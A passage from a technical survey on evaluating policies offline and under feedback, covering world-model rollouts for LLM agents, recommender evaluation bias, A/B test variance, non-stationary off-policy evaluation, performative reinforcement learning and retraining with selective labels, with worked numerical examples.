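Agents that browse websites or carry out long tasks in text are even harder to evaluate from a log. Their episodes are long and each step has an enormous number of possible actions, so importance weights become extreme. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found episodes where the new agent's and the logging agent's probabilities differed by a factor of up to about 10¹⁵.

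They replace the weights with rollouts in a learned simulator. The simulator turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. It predicts the next observation by starting from random noise and refining the noise in stages, based on the history and the agent's latest action. The agent under evaluation reads this prediction and chooses its next action, and another part of the simulator predicts the reward.

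Liu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, including online shopping and answering questions. In most configurations, they ranked five versions of one agent that differed in how often they took a random action: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. One configuration pooled ten versions of two agents. They determined the true ranking by running every version in the real task.

| Method | Mean rank correlation | Lowest of six |
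|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct value prediction | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 |

Self-normalised weighting had a correlation of at least 0.90 in three configurations, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to artificial ties that arose when weights became too small for the computer to represent. An estimator that has failed completely can therefore still show a high correlation over five policies.

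Only three of the six correlations in the simulator study were statistically significant at the 5% level. The agents also differed mainly in how often they acted at random, so ranking them was easier than choosing between two competent agents. The study measured how well the estimates ranked the agents, but not how close they were to each agent's actual value.

One reason to doubt the values is that the simulator favours observations after which the evaluated agent's likely actions resemble those in the log. In a real shop, the next page depends on what the agent has just done, not on what it will do later, so this guidance could make the simulated shop easier or harder than the real one. The guidance did help the ranking. Without it, the correlation on the shopping task fell from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run.

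### Held-out data favour the system that collected them

When the agent's own actions produced the log, held-out scores are also biased toward policies that act like that agent. In the log for "always ask", the assistant answered directly 90% of the time. If new policies are scored by how often they match held-out actions, "always answer directly" gets 90% and "always ask" gets 10%, although asking works better. Tests of recommenders are usually less crude, but users mostly click on what the old system showed them, so a new model that favors the same items will match more of the recorded clicks.

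Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, measured this bias with two datasets that also contain ratings of random items. In the first, 5,400 users of Yahoo!'s music service each rated ten randomly chosen songs. In the second, called Coat, 290 people each rated 24 coats they had picked themselves and 16 random ones.

One example uses two models on the Yahoo! data. The first learns to rank songs a user has interacted with above others, and the second predicts ratings. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when songs users like appear near the top.

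| Test data | Ratings | Ranking model | Rating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out records | 62,341 | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| Only the five most popular songs | 4,874 | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| Only the other 995 songs | 57,467 | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Randomly chosen songs | 54,000 | 0.169 | 0.172 |

The ranking model scores higher on the held-out records because of five songs. They account for 8% of the ratings but have a larger share of the influence on the overall score, because the score is averaged over users and a popular song near the top of a list affects it heavily. On the random songs, the ranking model scores lower by a tiny margin.

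The proposed correction groups the records by how likely the old system was to show each item. It scores a model within each group, then averages the scores, weighting each group by its share of the records. In this example, the ranking model gets 0.249 and the rating model 0.256, which is the right order. Neither dataset includes the probabilities of items being shown, so Jadidinejad and colleagues estimated them from the number of interactions with each item, which means the groups in effect separate popular items from the rest.

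They then ranked 104 models with each method and used Kendall's τ to measure agreement with the random ratings. If ties are ignored, τ can be converted into the share of model pairs that the method and the random ratings put in the same order.

| Method | Yahoo! | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records | 81% | 60% |
| Importance weighting with estimated propensities | 82% | 61% |
| Proposed correction | 86% | 64% |
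| Held-out records without the few most popular items | 86% | 75% |

The correction helps, but leaving out five popular items does as well on one dataset and much better on the other. These gains also depend on the metric. On Yahoo!, the correction is no better than ordinary held-out records when the score counts only the top 20 songs, and leaving out the popular songs makes the ranking considerably worse when it counts only the top five. In the Coat data, people chose the coats themselves, so the bias comes from their choices and not from a system.

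It is also debatable whether this is Simpson's paradox, which strictly requires one option to be better in every group and worse overall. Here each model is better in one group, so choosing between them requires deciding how much each group should count. Jadidinejad and colleagues argue that any reasonable method should prefer the model that does better on most of the records. But a model that does well on the few songs most people want might also serve users well. The ratings of random songs are better evidence than this majority argument, although rating a song on request differs from choosing what to play.

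### Medicine, where a live test is rarely possible

Jadidinejad and colleagues illustrate the strict form of Simpson's paradox with a study of kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and removal through a small puncture succeeded in 83% of another 350. Yet open surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly used it for large stones, which are harder to treat. At these success rates for each stone size, open surgery would have succeeded in about 83% of cases if all 700 patients had received it, and the puncture in about 78%.

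The correction works because someone recorded the size of the stones. An evaluation of a sepsis treatment policy needs equally complete records at every step of a hospital stay. Otherwise, hidden confounding can make a treatment that doctors reserve for the sickest patients look harmful.

Historical records can't show whether offline estimates for a new clinical policy would match live results. The deletion test by Wang and colleagues on sepsis records covered only the doctors' own policy, whose value was known from the complete histories. Nobody knows how those patients would have fared under a different policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists no healthcare system among its confirmed deployments of reinforcement learning. It attributes this to the cost and danger of live experiments, the difficulty of randomizing real decisions, and slow feedback. Clinical estimates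 therefore have no record of live tests like Criteo's.

### Live tests can also choose the wrong policy

A live test is itself an estimate, and can be a poor one when there is little data, though all of these comparisons treat the live test or the simulator as the truth. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) simulated A/B tests on records from a video app that included every user's response to every video. In one comparison of two fairly similar algorithms, the A/B test's averages ranked the worse one higher in 27% of 10,000 trials. Importance weighting on the first algorithm's log alone ranked it higher in 9%.

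The reason is that a comparison depends on the error in the difference between two estimates:

Var(V̂_A − V̂_B) = Var(V̂_A) + Var(V̂_B) − 2 · Cov(V̂_A, V̂_B).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. In an A/B test it is zero because the two groups consist of different users. Two offline estimates from the same log share sampling error. If the log happens to contain many easy requests, both estimates will be too high, and most of that error cancels in the difference.

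Suppose the old support assistant asks a question half the time and the new one asks 60% of the time, with the usual success rates for each action. The two policies' true values are 65% and 68%. With 100 users in each group, the A/B test estimates the new policy's value with a standard error of 4.7 points, slightly less than the 5.2 points from importance weighting on the old group's records. But for the difference between the policies, the standard error is 6.7 points in the A/B test and 1.6 points offline. The A/B test will rank the worse policy higher about a third of the time, and the offline comparison will do so about 3% of the time.

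This advantage depends on the two policies being similar. In the original comparison with "always ask", with 100 users per group, the A/B test almost never picks the worse policy, but the offline comparison picks it about one time in seven. Having many possible actions also makes offline comparisons less reliable, and at Criteo it made uncapped weighting useless.

In Konishi and colleagues' simulations, the offline method also had correct propensities, full coverage and a log from the same users under the same conditions. Those users responded to a given video the same way regardless of what the algorithm usually showed them. The error rates apply to small experiments, because with enough users both methods find the better policy.

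Konishi and colleagues don't conclude that teams should stop running A/B tests. They propose analysing the tests better. Their method multiplies each reward by

(π_A(a | x) − π_B(a | x)) / (π_A(a | x) + π_B(a | x)),

averages the results within each group and adds the two averages. The multiplier always lies between −1 and 1, so no record can dominate, and records of actions that both policies take equally often drop out. In one simulation, the method needed 100 to 200 records to get the error rate down to 5%, while the ordinary averages needed 350 to 400.

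The new method had the lowest error rate in all the experiments, but the proof covers only part of the variance. In the comparison with "always ask", its variance is about 13% higher than that of the plain averages. The method helps most in tests of small changes, which are the most common kind.

### Where the studies agree

The failures were all caused by thin coverage in the logs. Criteo's cap removed the actions that new policies favoured, the pricing log lacked customers who expected no discount, and the music log had little data on songs that few people had heard. The effect of the choice of estimator is less predictable. Fitted Q-evaluation was the best method in the pricing simulation when the log was varied, but it was nearly useless for language-model agents.

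The evidence best supports using offline estimates to choose which policies to test live. Even the optimistic Spotify study claims no more than that. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Meta's reinforcement learning platform requires an offline evaluation before any launch, but as a step toward live use.

There is much less evidence that the estimated values are accurate. In the survey's cases, gains range from tens of percent to over 100% in simulators and on historical data, but from a fraction of a percent to a few percent against a live control group. These results come from different systems, so the gap doesn't measure the error of any one estimate. Still, an offline estimate of a 30% improvement over a well-tuned product is more likely to result from a mistake in the evaluation than from a real gain of that size.

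## Evaluating an agent that changes what it is measured on

An offline estimate can be precise and still fail to predict how a policy will perform once users adapt to it. In the support assistant's log, clarifying questions had a success rate of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.04. Suppose the team launches "always ask", users gradually tire of the questions, and the rate settles at 0.60. A log a hundred times as large would have cut the standard error to 0.004 and given an interval of about 0.79 to 0.81, but the team still could not have predicted the drop from it. The assistant asked only one time in ten, so its log can't distinguish users who would put up with constant questions from users who would leave.

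Let V(A; B) be the value of policy A in the environment that policy B has shaped. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, use a similar two-part measure for prediction models. The standard estimators, applied to a log from policy B, estimate V(A; B), but after launch the team gets V(A; A). The gain from replacing B with A is

V(A; A) − V(B; B) = [V(A; B) − V(B; B)] + [V(A; A) − V(A; B)].

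For the support assistant, this is 0.07 = 0.27 − 0.20, so asking is still better than the old policy, but by 7 percentage points instead of 27. A performatively optimal policy has the highest V(A; A), while a performatively stable one is the best policy for the environment it produces.

A short live test can mislead in the same way, because its users still have the habits they formed under the old policy. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) warn in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the effect during an experiment does not always predict the effect once users have adjusted. They worked on Google's search ads, where people can become more or less inclined to interact with ads over time (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*).

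Two experiments at the music service Pandora show how large and slow such changes can be. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners' long-run sensitivity to ads was three times the short-run estimate. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes the other experiment, which covered more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect of ads on listening took more than a year to stabilize, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

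### Change from outside and change from the agent

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) calls a change *passive* if it comes only from outside, *active* if the agent's past actions cause it, and *hybrid* if both happen together. Healthcare is an example of hybrid change, because hospitals change for their own reasons and past treatments affect the health of the population that later policies will treat.

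If change is purely passive, the future is the same whichever policy runs, and the calendar may help to predict it. Standard estimators only estimate what a policy would have earned during the period of the log. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) estimates a policy's value at a future date by using the logged records that share a feature with that date, such as the month or the day of the week. To predict next December from one year of evenly spread records, the method uses only the records from last December and weights each by an additional factor of 12.

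It then uses a reward model to correct for other differences between the two Decembers. If the true success rate falls by 3 points from one December to the next and the model predicts a fall of 1 point, the estimate will be 2 points too high. Narrower categories make the records more alike but leave fewer of them. The log must also contain the category being evaluated, so data from January to June would not be enough. Last December's users had dealt only with the old assistant, so the method can't show how they would react to a new one.

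Lee and Zrnic describe hybrid change with a mixture,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ,

where Dₜ(θ) is the distribution of the data at time t after model θ goes live. D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, Pₜ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ is the outside part's share. Suppose 30% of requests come from first-time users, who have no history with the assistant. If "always ask" resolves 80% of their requests and 60% of everyone else's, the overall rate is 66%. If a confusing software update then lowers the first-time users' rate to 70%, the overall rate falls to 63%.

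A team that sees only the overall rate can't tell which part caused a decline. This matters because changing the policy may stop an active decline but won't stop a passive one.

### A robot that wears out its own motors

Chandak and colleagues illustrate active change with a robot that does one task a day. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears the motors and so lowers the next day's reward for both by a small fraction. On any single day, running is better than walking. But if the fraction is 1%, always running earns about 866 over 200 days, while always walking earns 1,600. A method that treats the wear as externally caused will recommend running every day and make the damage worse.

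Their method, OPEN, forecasts a policy's performance from one long history that nobody can restart. It assumes that performance may change, but only by a fixed rule. Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected return of policy π in episode i. Then Jᵢ(π) and the policy run in episode i must determine the probability distribution of Jᵢ₊₁(π). For the robot, today's reward for running and whether it runs today must be enough to predict tomorrow's reward for running, by the same rule on day 10 as on day 1,000. A more general version uses several past values of J.

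Suppose the agent ran on a random 20% of days under the old policy and walked on the rest, and the team wants to evaluate a policy of always running. OPEN first uses importance weighting to estimate what the target policy would have earned in each logged episode. Running days get a weight of 5 and walking days get 0.

The resulting series shows how the reward for running changes while the robot mostly walks. If running earns 10 today, tomorrow it will earn 9.9 if the robot runs today and 10 if it walks. The average in the log is 0.2 × 9.9 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.98, which suggests a decline of 0.2% a day instead of 1%. OPEN therefore makes a second correction, for the action that shaped the next day's environment:

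Yᵢ = ρᵢ · ρᵢ₊₁ · Gᵢ₊₁.

Here ρᵢ is the importance weight of episode i, and Gᵢ₊₁ is the logged return of the next episode. Now only pairs of consecutive running days count, each with a weight of 25, and the average is the correct 9.9. But such pairs make up 4% of the log.

OPEN then needs a rule that predicts Yᵢ from the current performance Jᵢ(π), but it has only a noisy estimate of Jᵢ(π). Noise in a regression's input flattens the fitted line if the noise is unrelated to the target, and a longer log does not remove this bias. For a line through zero, the slope is multiplied by S / (S + N), where S is the average squared performance and N is the variance of the noise. If the true slope is 0.99 and N is a quarter of S, the fitted slope is about 0.79, so the forecast falls by 21% a day instead of 1%.

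The remedy is an *instrumental variable*, which is related to the input but not to the noise in it. OPEN uses the estimate from the episode before the input's. This earlier estimate helps predict performance in the input's episode, but Chandak and colleagues prove that it is uncorrelated with the error in the input. The method predicts the input from the earlier estimate, which filters out the noise, and then predicts Yᵢ from the filtered value. It forecasts further ahead by feeding each prediction back into the rule. The fitted rule converges to the true one as the log grows, provided that the rules are linear, the log has full coverage and successive estimates are correlated.

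Chandak and colleagues tested a less noisy version that applies the weights to the regression errors instead of the targets. Besides the robot, they simulated three systems:

- a car whose engine weakens more the faster it drives (active change)
- a diabetes patient whose body switches back and forth between two known settings (passive change)
- four air ambulances serving 34 zones, where the rate of urgent calls rises and falls and heavy use slows the ambulances (hybrid change)

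In each test, OPEN used 2,000 logged episodes to predict the target policy's returns over the next 200. The researchers ran 30 trials for each speed of change and found the true returns by running the policy in copies of the simulator.

The bias of ordinary self-normalised weighting grew with the speed of change. A method that fits a trend and assumes all change is passive generally did better, and OPEN did better still. In one run with the robot, OPEN correctly predicted that a policy that runs more often would make performance fall faster than it had in the log. Its estimates were sometimes very noisy when change was fast, and ordinary weighting worked better when nothing changed. OPEN gives no confidence intervals, and Chandak and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to use it in its current form where safety is critical.

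### A motor that fails without warning

In all these simulations, the researchers programmed the changes as steady wear or regular swings. They also describe a case that violates OPEN's assumption, in which a motor deteriorates without affecting performance until it fails.

Suppose the robot's motor can survive exactly 500 runs and shows no wear before then. Over 2,000 days, the old policy has run 400 times and earned 10 each time. OPEN finds no decline and forecasts a total of 2,000 for the next 200 days if the robot runs daily. But the motor fails after 100 days, and the robot earns 1,000. Past performance can't reveal the problem, because the robot earns the same with a new motor as with one about to fail. A vibration sensor might help, but only if someone knows from other motors what the readings mean.

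The support assistant raises a similar problem. If an episode is one day with 1,000 requests, OPEN would need days on which the assistant asked a question every time, and with a propensity of 0.1 such a day will never occur. The log is more useful if an episode is one user's visit. Among 100,000 users, about 1,000 get a question on both of their first two visits, and 100 get one on each of their first three. If each question makes users slightly less patient, the effect will appear in these users' data. But if people tolerate nine questions in a row and leave at the tenth, only one user in ten billion would receive enough questions to reveal it. Treating each user's history separately also misses reactions that spread between people, such as complaints that put off new customers.

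### Evaluating a learner that would have collected different data

A company that wants to deploy an algorithm that keeps learning needs to know how the algorithm would gather its own data. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that training on 70% of a log and testing on the other 30% does not show this. It evaluates the policy the algorithm learns from data it did not collect, but a live algorithm would choose its own actions and so see different data.

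They replay the log to the algorithm one record at a time. The simplest of their three evaluators needs no propensities. It sorts the records into queues, one for each combination of state and action. When the algorithm chooses an action, the evaluator takes a record from the matching queue and reveals its reward and next state. The algorithm learns from these and chooses again, until the matching queue is empty. On the support assistant's log, an algorithm that asked a question half the time would use up the 100 logged questions after about 200 decisions, leaving some 800 direct answers unused.

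Another evaluator uses propensities to decide whether to accept each record in the current state. It accepts a record of action a with probability

π(a | s) / (M · μ(a | s)),

where π is the algorithm's current policy, μ is the logging policy, and M is the largest ratio of π to μ over all actions. When the algorithm behaves much like the logging policy, the evaluator accepts most records, and it is less likely to stop because one rare action has run out. The third evaluator accepts or rejects whole episodes in a similar way. It works even if the recorded state is incomplete, but it uses up long episodes very quickly.

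As long as a replay continues, each new record has the same distribution as the algorithm would have encountered live, but the stopping point can still cause bias. Suppose the log almost always contains one action, while the algorithm chooses between two equally often. Replays in which it picks the rare action tend to end early, so later averages come mostly from replays in which it picked the common one. If the common action leads to higher rewards, the algorithm will look better than it is. Keeping M fixed removes this bias in the whole-episode method, but in most tests that version accepted hardly any episodes.

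Mandel and colleagues also tested a simulator fitted to 100 records from a small artificial problem. The simulator was fairly accurate at first, but soon made the algorithm appear to learn much faster than it really did. The replay that filtered records by state was much more accurate and stopped when its data ran out.

A more realistic test used data from 11,550 players of an educational game about fractions, with rewards for learning and for not quitting. Each episode had four decisions, and the algorithm being evaluated chose its actions partly at random. The whole-episode method could evaluate the algorithm for an average of 261 episodes, and the state-by-state method for 174. Evaluating even a few hundred episodes of learning can therefore require data from thousands of players.

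These guarantees assume a stationary environment. Replay accounts for the different data that an algorithm would choose, but it uses the reactions of people who had dealt with the old policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses old A/B tests to decide whether an adaptive policy is worth deploying, and suggests controlled live experiments to check how reliable such decisions are in more complex settings.

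### Which history produced the feedback?

*Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) analyses systems in which earlier choices have lasting effects. One example is a coding agent that does a series of tasks in the same workspace. Before each task, a selector chooses a *configuration*, which combines a prompt with a version of the model's parameters. The code from earlier tasks stays in the workspace, so each configuration starts with code that depends on previous choices.

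Let F₂(a, b) be the loss on the second task if the agent used configuration a for the first task and b for the second. An agent that switched from a to b incurred this loss. To judge b as a permanent choice, one needs F₂(b, b), the loss if the agent had used b for both tasks. The two losses can differ because code left behind by a may cause a failure on the second task.

Kim and colleagues compare a selector with the best single configuration used from the start, and divide the difference in loss into three parts. *Selection* measures how well the selector chose among its candidates, with each candidate judged on the history it would have produced by itself. *Restriction* is the loss added by not having better candidates. The *state effect* is the difference between the loss on the actual history and the loss the same choices would have had on their own histories.

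The state effect can be negative. Suppose the support assistant fails on 50% of requests if it always answers directly and on 40% if it always asks. If it alternates daily, users don't tire of its questions, so it fails on 22% of requests on the days it asks and still on 50% on the days it answers. The overall failure rate is then 36%, 4 points better than always asking. Selection adds 5 points, because the two policies' own failure rates average 45%, and the state effect subtracts 9.

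Judging each choice only in the situation that earlier choices led to can hide the damage those earlier choices did. If the first configuration permanently breaks the workspace, every later task will fail whichever configuration the selector picks. The selector will seem to have made no mistakes after the first task, although another configuration, used from the start, might have succeeded on every task. Kim and colleagues prove that such a selector can have zero regret by this measure and still do worse than a fixed configuration on all but one task.

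They also calculate how much the type of feedback matters if a choice stops affecting the loss after a known number of rounds. The table applies their upper bounds to four candidates and 1,000 rounds, where each choice affects the loss for four further rounds. Each loss is between 0 and 1, and each bound uses its best settings.

| Feedback after each round | Bound on the expected total excess loss |
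|---|---|
| Every candidate's loss on its own history | 151 |
| One candidate's loss on its own history | 182 |
| Only the loss of the deployed configuration | 667 |

With only deployment feedback, the selector keeps each configuration for a block of 20 rounds so that most of the block is free of earlier influences, but it can then compare candidates only 50 times. The other two kinds of feedback require separate copies of the system in which a candidate has been running from the start. Such copies are feasible for a coding workspace but not for a population of users.

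Their experiments confirm that good selection doesn't guarantee good results. In one test, a language model wrote database queries. A selector that could change only the prompt chose well among its 6 candidates, but it failed more often than a selector with 24 combinations of prompts and parameters because its candidates were weaker. In simulations with lasting effects, switching less often improved results when mixed histories were harmful and worsened them when mixed histories were beneficial.

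### From the old environment to the new one

Any estimate of V(A; A) from an old log needs an assumption about how the environment reacts. The simplest assumption is that it doesn't react. Malmir and colleagues explicitly assume that, in their ad system, showing a given ad in a given situation has the same distribution of results under the new policy as under the old one. This assumption is more plausible for a small change in ranking than for an assistant that goes from asking 10% of the time to always asking.

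A weaker assumption limits how strongly the environment can react. Lee and Zrnic call an environment ε-sensitive if the difference between the data distributions that two models produce is at most ε times the difference between the models. Suppose the success rate of the assistant's questions falls by 0 to 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in how often it asks. Going from asking 10% of the time to 100% then lowers the success rate by at most 27 points. Apart from sampling error, the value of "always ask" therefore lies between 0.80 and 0.53, which is no better than the old policy.

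The assistant asked at the same rate throughout the old log, so the team can't use that log to find the limit. The team has to get it from users who have experienced different rates for long enough to react, or from a comparable product.

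## Where repeated retraining leads

Since an old log can't show how users will react to a new policy, many teams launch the policy, collect a log under it and train again. If users react to each version, each round of training solves a slightly different problem from the last. The process may settle on one policy or keep switching between several, and even if it settles, the policy may not be a good one.

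### A policy that retraining would leave alone

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, define the two kinds of policy that a team might aim for. With V(A; B) again standing for the value of policy A in the environment that policy B has shaped, a performatively stable policy S satisfies

V(S; S) ≥ V(A; S) for every policy A,

and a performatively optimal policy P satisfies

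V(P; P) ≥ V(A; A) for every policy A.

Retraining compares candidate policies in the current environment, so it can only converge to a stable policy. Mandal and colleagues show that this policy may not be the best one, using a problem with one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, then a earns 0.5 − εθ and b earns 0.5 + εθ. For example, a could be a free tip and b a sales offer, where customers who get more tips respond better to offers but value each tip less. With ε = 0.2, the rewards are as follows.

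| Share of action a | Reward for a | Reward for b | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.300 |

The optimal policy takes action a 25% of the time and earns 0.525. A team that retrains on this policy's log will see that action b earned 0.55 and action a earned only 0.45, so it will switch to b entirely. The team expects to earn 0.55 but earns 0.500, because b worked well only while customers were also getting a. Always taking b is the only stable policy. The log from that policy contains no records of action a, so the team has no evidence that a mixture would earn more.

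### Why retraining can converge

Suppose two teams start from different policies and each retrains once on data from its own users. If this always shrinks the distance between their policies by at least some fixed factor, retraining is a *contraction*. Then if one team starts at the stable policy, which retraining doesn't change, the other team's policy must get closer to it in every round.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* restates the basic theorem for prediction models, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. Each round multiplies the distance between two models by at most

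k = ε · β / c.

Here ε limits how strongly the data react to a change in the model, β measures how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss function, and c measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. If k is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold, but the same reduction can take 66 rounds if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the theorem does not guarantee that retraining converges.

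Reinforcement learning lacks the curvature that c measures. A tiny change in rewards can make the best policy jump from always taking one action to always taking another. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the return,

(λ/2) · Σ d(s, a)²,

where d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The penalty is smallest when a policy spreads its choices evenly, and it makes the best policy change gradually as rewards change. Adding such a penalty is known as *regularisation*.

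In the one-state problem with a discount factor of 0.9, one can work out the effect exactly. If the current policy takes action a with probability θ, the retrained policy takes it with probability

0.5 − (0.02 / λ) · θ,

or never, if this number is negative. With λ = 0.04, a team that starts at 25% moves to 37.5%, then 31.3%, then 34.4%, and converges to 33.3%. That policy earns 0.522, so the penalty happens to help here by keeping some of action a. With λ = 0.01, the team goes from 25% to 0%, then to 50%, then back to 0%, and alternates between the last two forever, earning 0.500 each time. Any λ above 0.02 is enough for convergence.

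### How much regularisation the theorem requires

The general theorem by Mandal and colleagues guarantees convergence if

λ > 12 · S^1.5 · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p limit how much the rewards and the transition probabilities change when d changes. In the one-state problem, the transition probabilities don't change, so ε_p is zero. The values of d add up to 10 when γ = 0.9, so any change in θ is ten times as large when measured in d, and ε_r is 0.02 instead of 0.2. The threshold is then 12 × 0.04 / 0.0001 = 4,800, which is 240,000 times the value the problem requires.

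So large a penalty guarantees convergence, but the resulting policy takes each action almost exactly half the time and earns 0.500, no more than the stable policy without a penalty. With 100 states and the same ε_r, the threshold for the guarantee rises to 4.8 million, even if the transitions still don't react to the policy.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and retraining can work far below it. Mandal and colleagues simulated a grid in which a learning agent steers towards a goal while other agents, which respond to each new policy, may override its moves. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, retraining converged when their responses changed smoothly but failed when they were close to all-or-nothing. Larger values of λ sped up convergence.

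A team also has to learn from a log, because it sees the new environment only through data collected by the policy it deployed. Each round is therefore an offline reinforcement learning problem, and the finite-data version of the theorem assumes that the log covers the policy that would be best in the current environment. In the simulation, the learned policy fluctuated around the stable policy when logs were small and stayed closer to it when they were larger.

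Mandal and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for environments that react only weakly. With a suitable λ, the gap in performance between the retrained policy and the optimal one goes to zero as the environment's reaction does. This gives some support to ordinary retraining for small adjustments to a product, but less for an assistant whose users are learning to avoid it.

### Environments that react slowly

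These results assume that the environment adjusts fully before the next round. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets each environment depend on the previous environment as well as the current policy. Suppose that switching the support assistant to "always ask" eventually lowers the success rate of its questions from 80% to 60%. If half of the remaining gap closes each month, the rate is 70% after one month, 65% after two and 62.5% after three. A team that retrains after the first month will overestimate the eventual success rate by 10 percentage points.

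One remedy is to keep the policy in place for several months and train only on the last month's records, but this leaves most of the log unused. Rank and colleagues propose *mixed delayed repeated retraining*, which also uses the earlier months but takes fewer records from them. If each month contributes 2.5 times as many records as the month before, the three months make up 10%, 26% and 64% of the training data. The average success rate in these data is 63.9% instead of 62.5%, so the estimate is slightly more out of date, but the team has 56% more records than from the last month alone.

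The convergence proof requires old records to lose weight faster than old conditions lose their influence. In this example, each month must contribute more than twice as much as the previous one. The method saves the most data when the environment changes slowly, because old records stay relevant for longer and the weights can be more even.

In a similar grid simulation, the mixed method settled faster than either retraining after every deployment or using only the latest data, whether the other agent moved 50% or 15% of the way to its new response in each round. The measure was the distance from the average of each run's last ten policies, so a method can score well by settling quickly on a mediocre policy.

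### Searching for the optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm that tries small variations of the current policy instead of retraining in a fixed environment. It measures the value of each variation in the environment that variation produces, then moves the policy in the direction that improved the results.

In the one-state problem, suppose the team currently takes action a 10% of the time. It deploys one version at 9%, which earns 0.5148, and one at 11%, which earns 0.5172. The second does better, so the team increases the share of a, and further steps lead to the optimum at 25%. With ordinary retraining, the team would compare the two actions at 10%, find that a earns 0.48 and b earns 0.52, and reduce the share of a, moving away from the optimum.

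The algorithm also adds a bonus for randomness. If the bonus is large enough relative to the environment's reaction, and the policy visits every state often enough, the algorithm comes as close as desired to the policy that is best when the bonus counts as part of the reward. In the paper's simulation, the algorithm did better than repeated retraining both with and without the bonus.

The difficulty is that the number of trials grows as 1/error⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many policy evaluations. This may be practical in a simulator. On a real product, each evaluation means deploying a policy to actual users and waiting for them to adjust, which took more than a year for some effects of advertising at Pandora. A company could run many trials at once on separate groups of users, but only if the groups don't influence each other.

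### Retraining on accepted cases only

All of this assumes that the team sees the outcomes it needs, but a lender sees no outcomes for applicants its current model rejects. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, published in October 2026, shows that these missing outcomes can make retraining fail even if applicants don't react to the model.

The proof uses two types of applicants, all of whom would repay. Type −1 makes up 90% of applicants and type 1 makes up 10%. The lender's model has a single parameter θ between 0 and some limit B. It predicts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) for type x, and the lender accepts anyone for whom θx is at least zero. Since the model has no other parameter, raising the prediction for one type lowers it for the other.

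If the lender could see every outcome, it would choose θ = 0, which gives both types a 50% chance of repaying. This is the best the model can do for the majority. With any θ above zero, the lender accepts only type 1. These applicants all repay, so retraining raises their predictions as high as possible by pushing θ to B, as far from the best value as the model allows. If B is 5, the model gives type −1 a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would. Its average loss over all applicants is about 4.5, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0, but its loss on accepted applicants is almost zero.

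This trade-off would not arise with a more flexible model. The example shows how bad the error can be, but not how often it is that bad.

The paper's remedy uses the recorded features of rejected applicants together with limits on how likely they are to repay. Suppose the probability for an applicant lies between l and u. Let ℓ₀ be the model's loss if the applicant defaults, and Δ the extra loss if the applicant repays instead. The expected loss is ℓ₀ plus Δ times the repayment probability, so its largest possible value occurs at l or u. The *worst-case loss* is a smooth upper bound on that value:

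ℓ₀ + log( e^(l·Δ) + e^(u·Δ) ).

If the model predicts a 30% chance of repayment, ℓ₀ is 0.36 and Δ is 0.85. With limits of 20% and 60%, the expected loss is between 0.53 and 0.87, and the formula gives 1.40. The formula's excess over the upper value is never more than log 2, or about 0.69. When the limits are close together, this excess is nearly the same for every model, so it hardly affects which model the lender chooses. The lender uses this loss for rejected applicants and the ordinary loss for accepted ones.

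For logistic regression, the paper proves that one round of this robust retraining ends within a distance

(R / c) · E[ (1 − O) · (u − l) ]

of where retraining with all the outcomes would end. R is the largest size of an applicant's feature vector, c is the curvature of the loss, and O is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. Over many rounds, the distance to the true stable model is eventually at most the largest such one-round gap divided by 1 − k. If the lender rejects 40% of applicants, R/c is 1 and k is 0.5, limits of 0 and 1 guarantee only a distance of 0.8. Limits 10 points apart reduce it to 0.08. Robust retraining may keep moving within this distance, because the paper doesn't prove that it converges.

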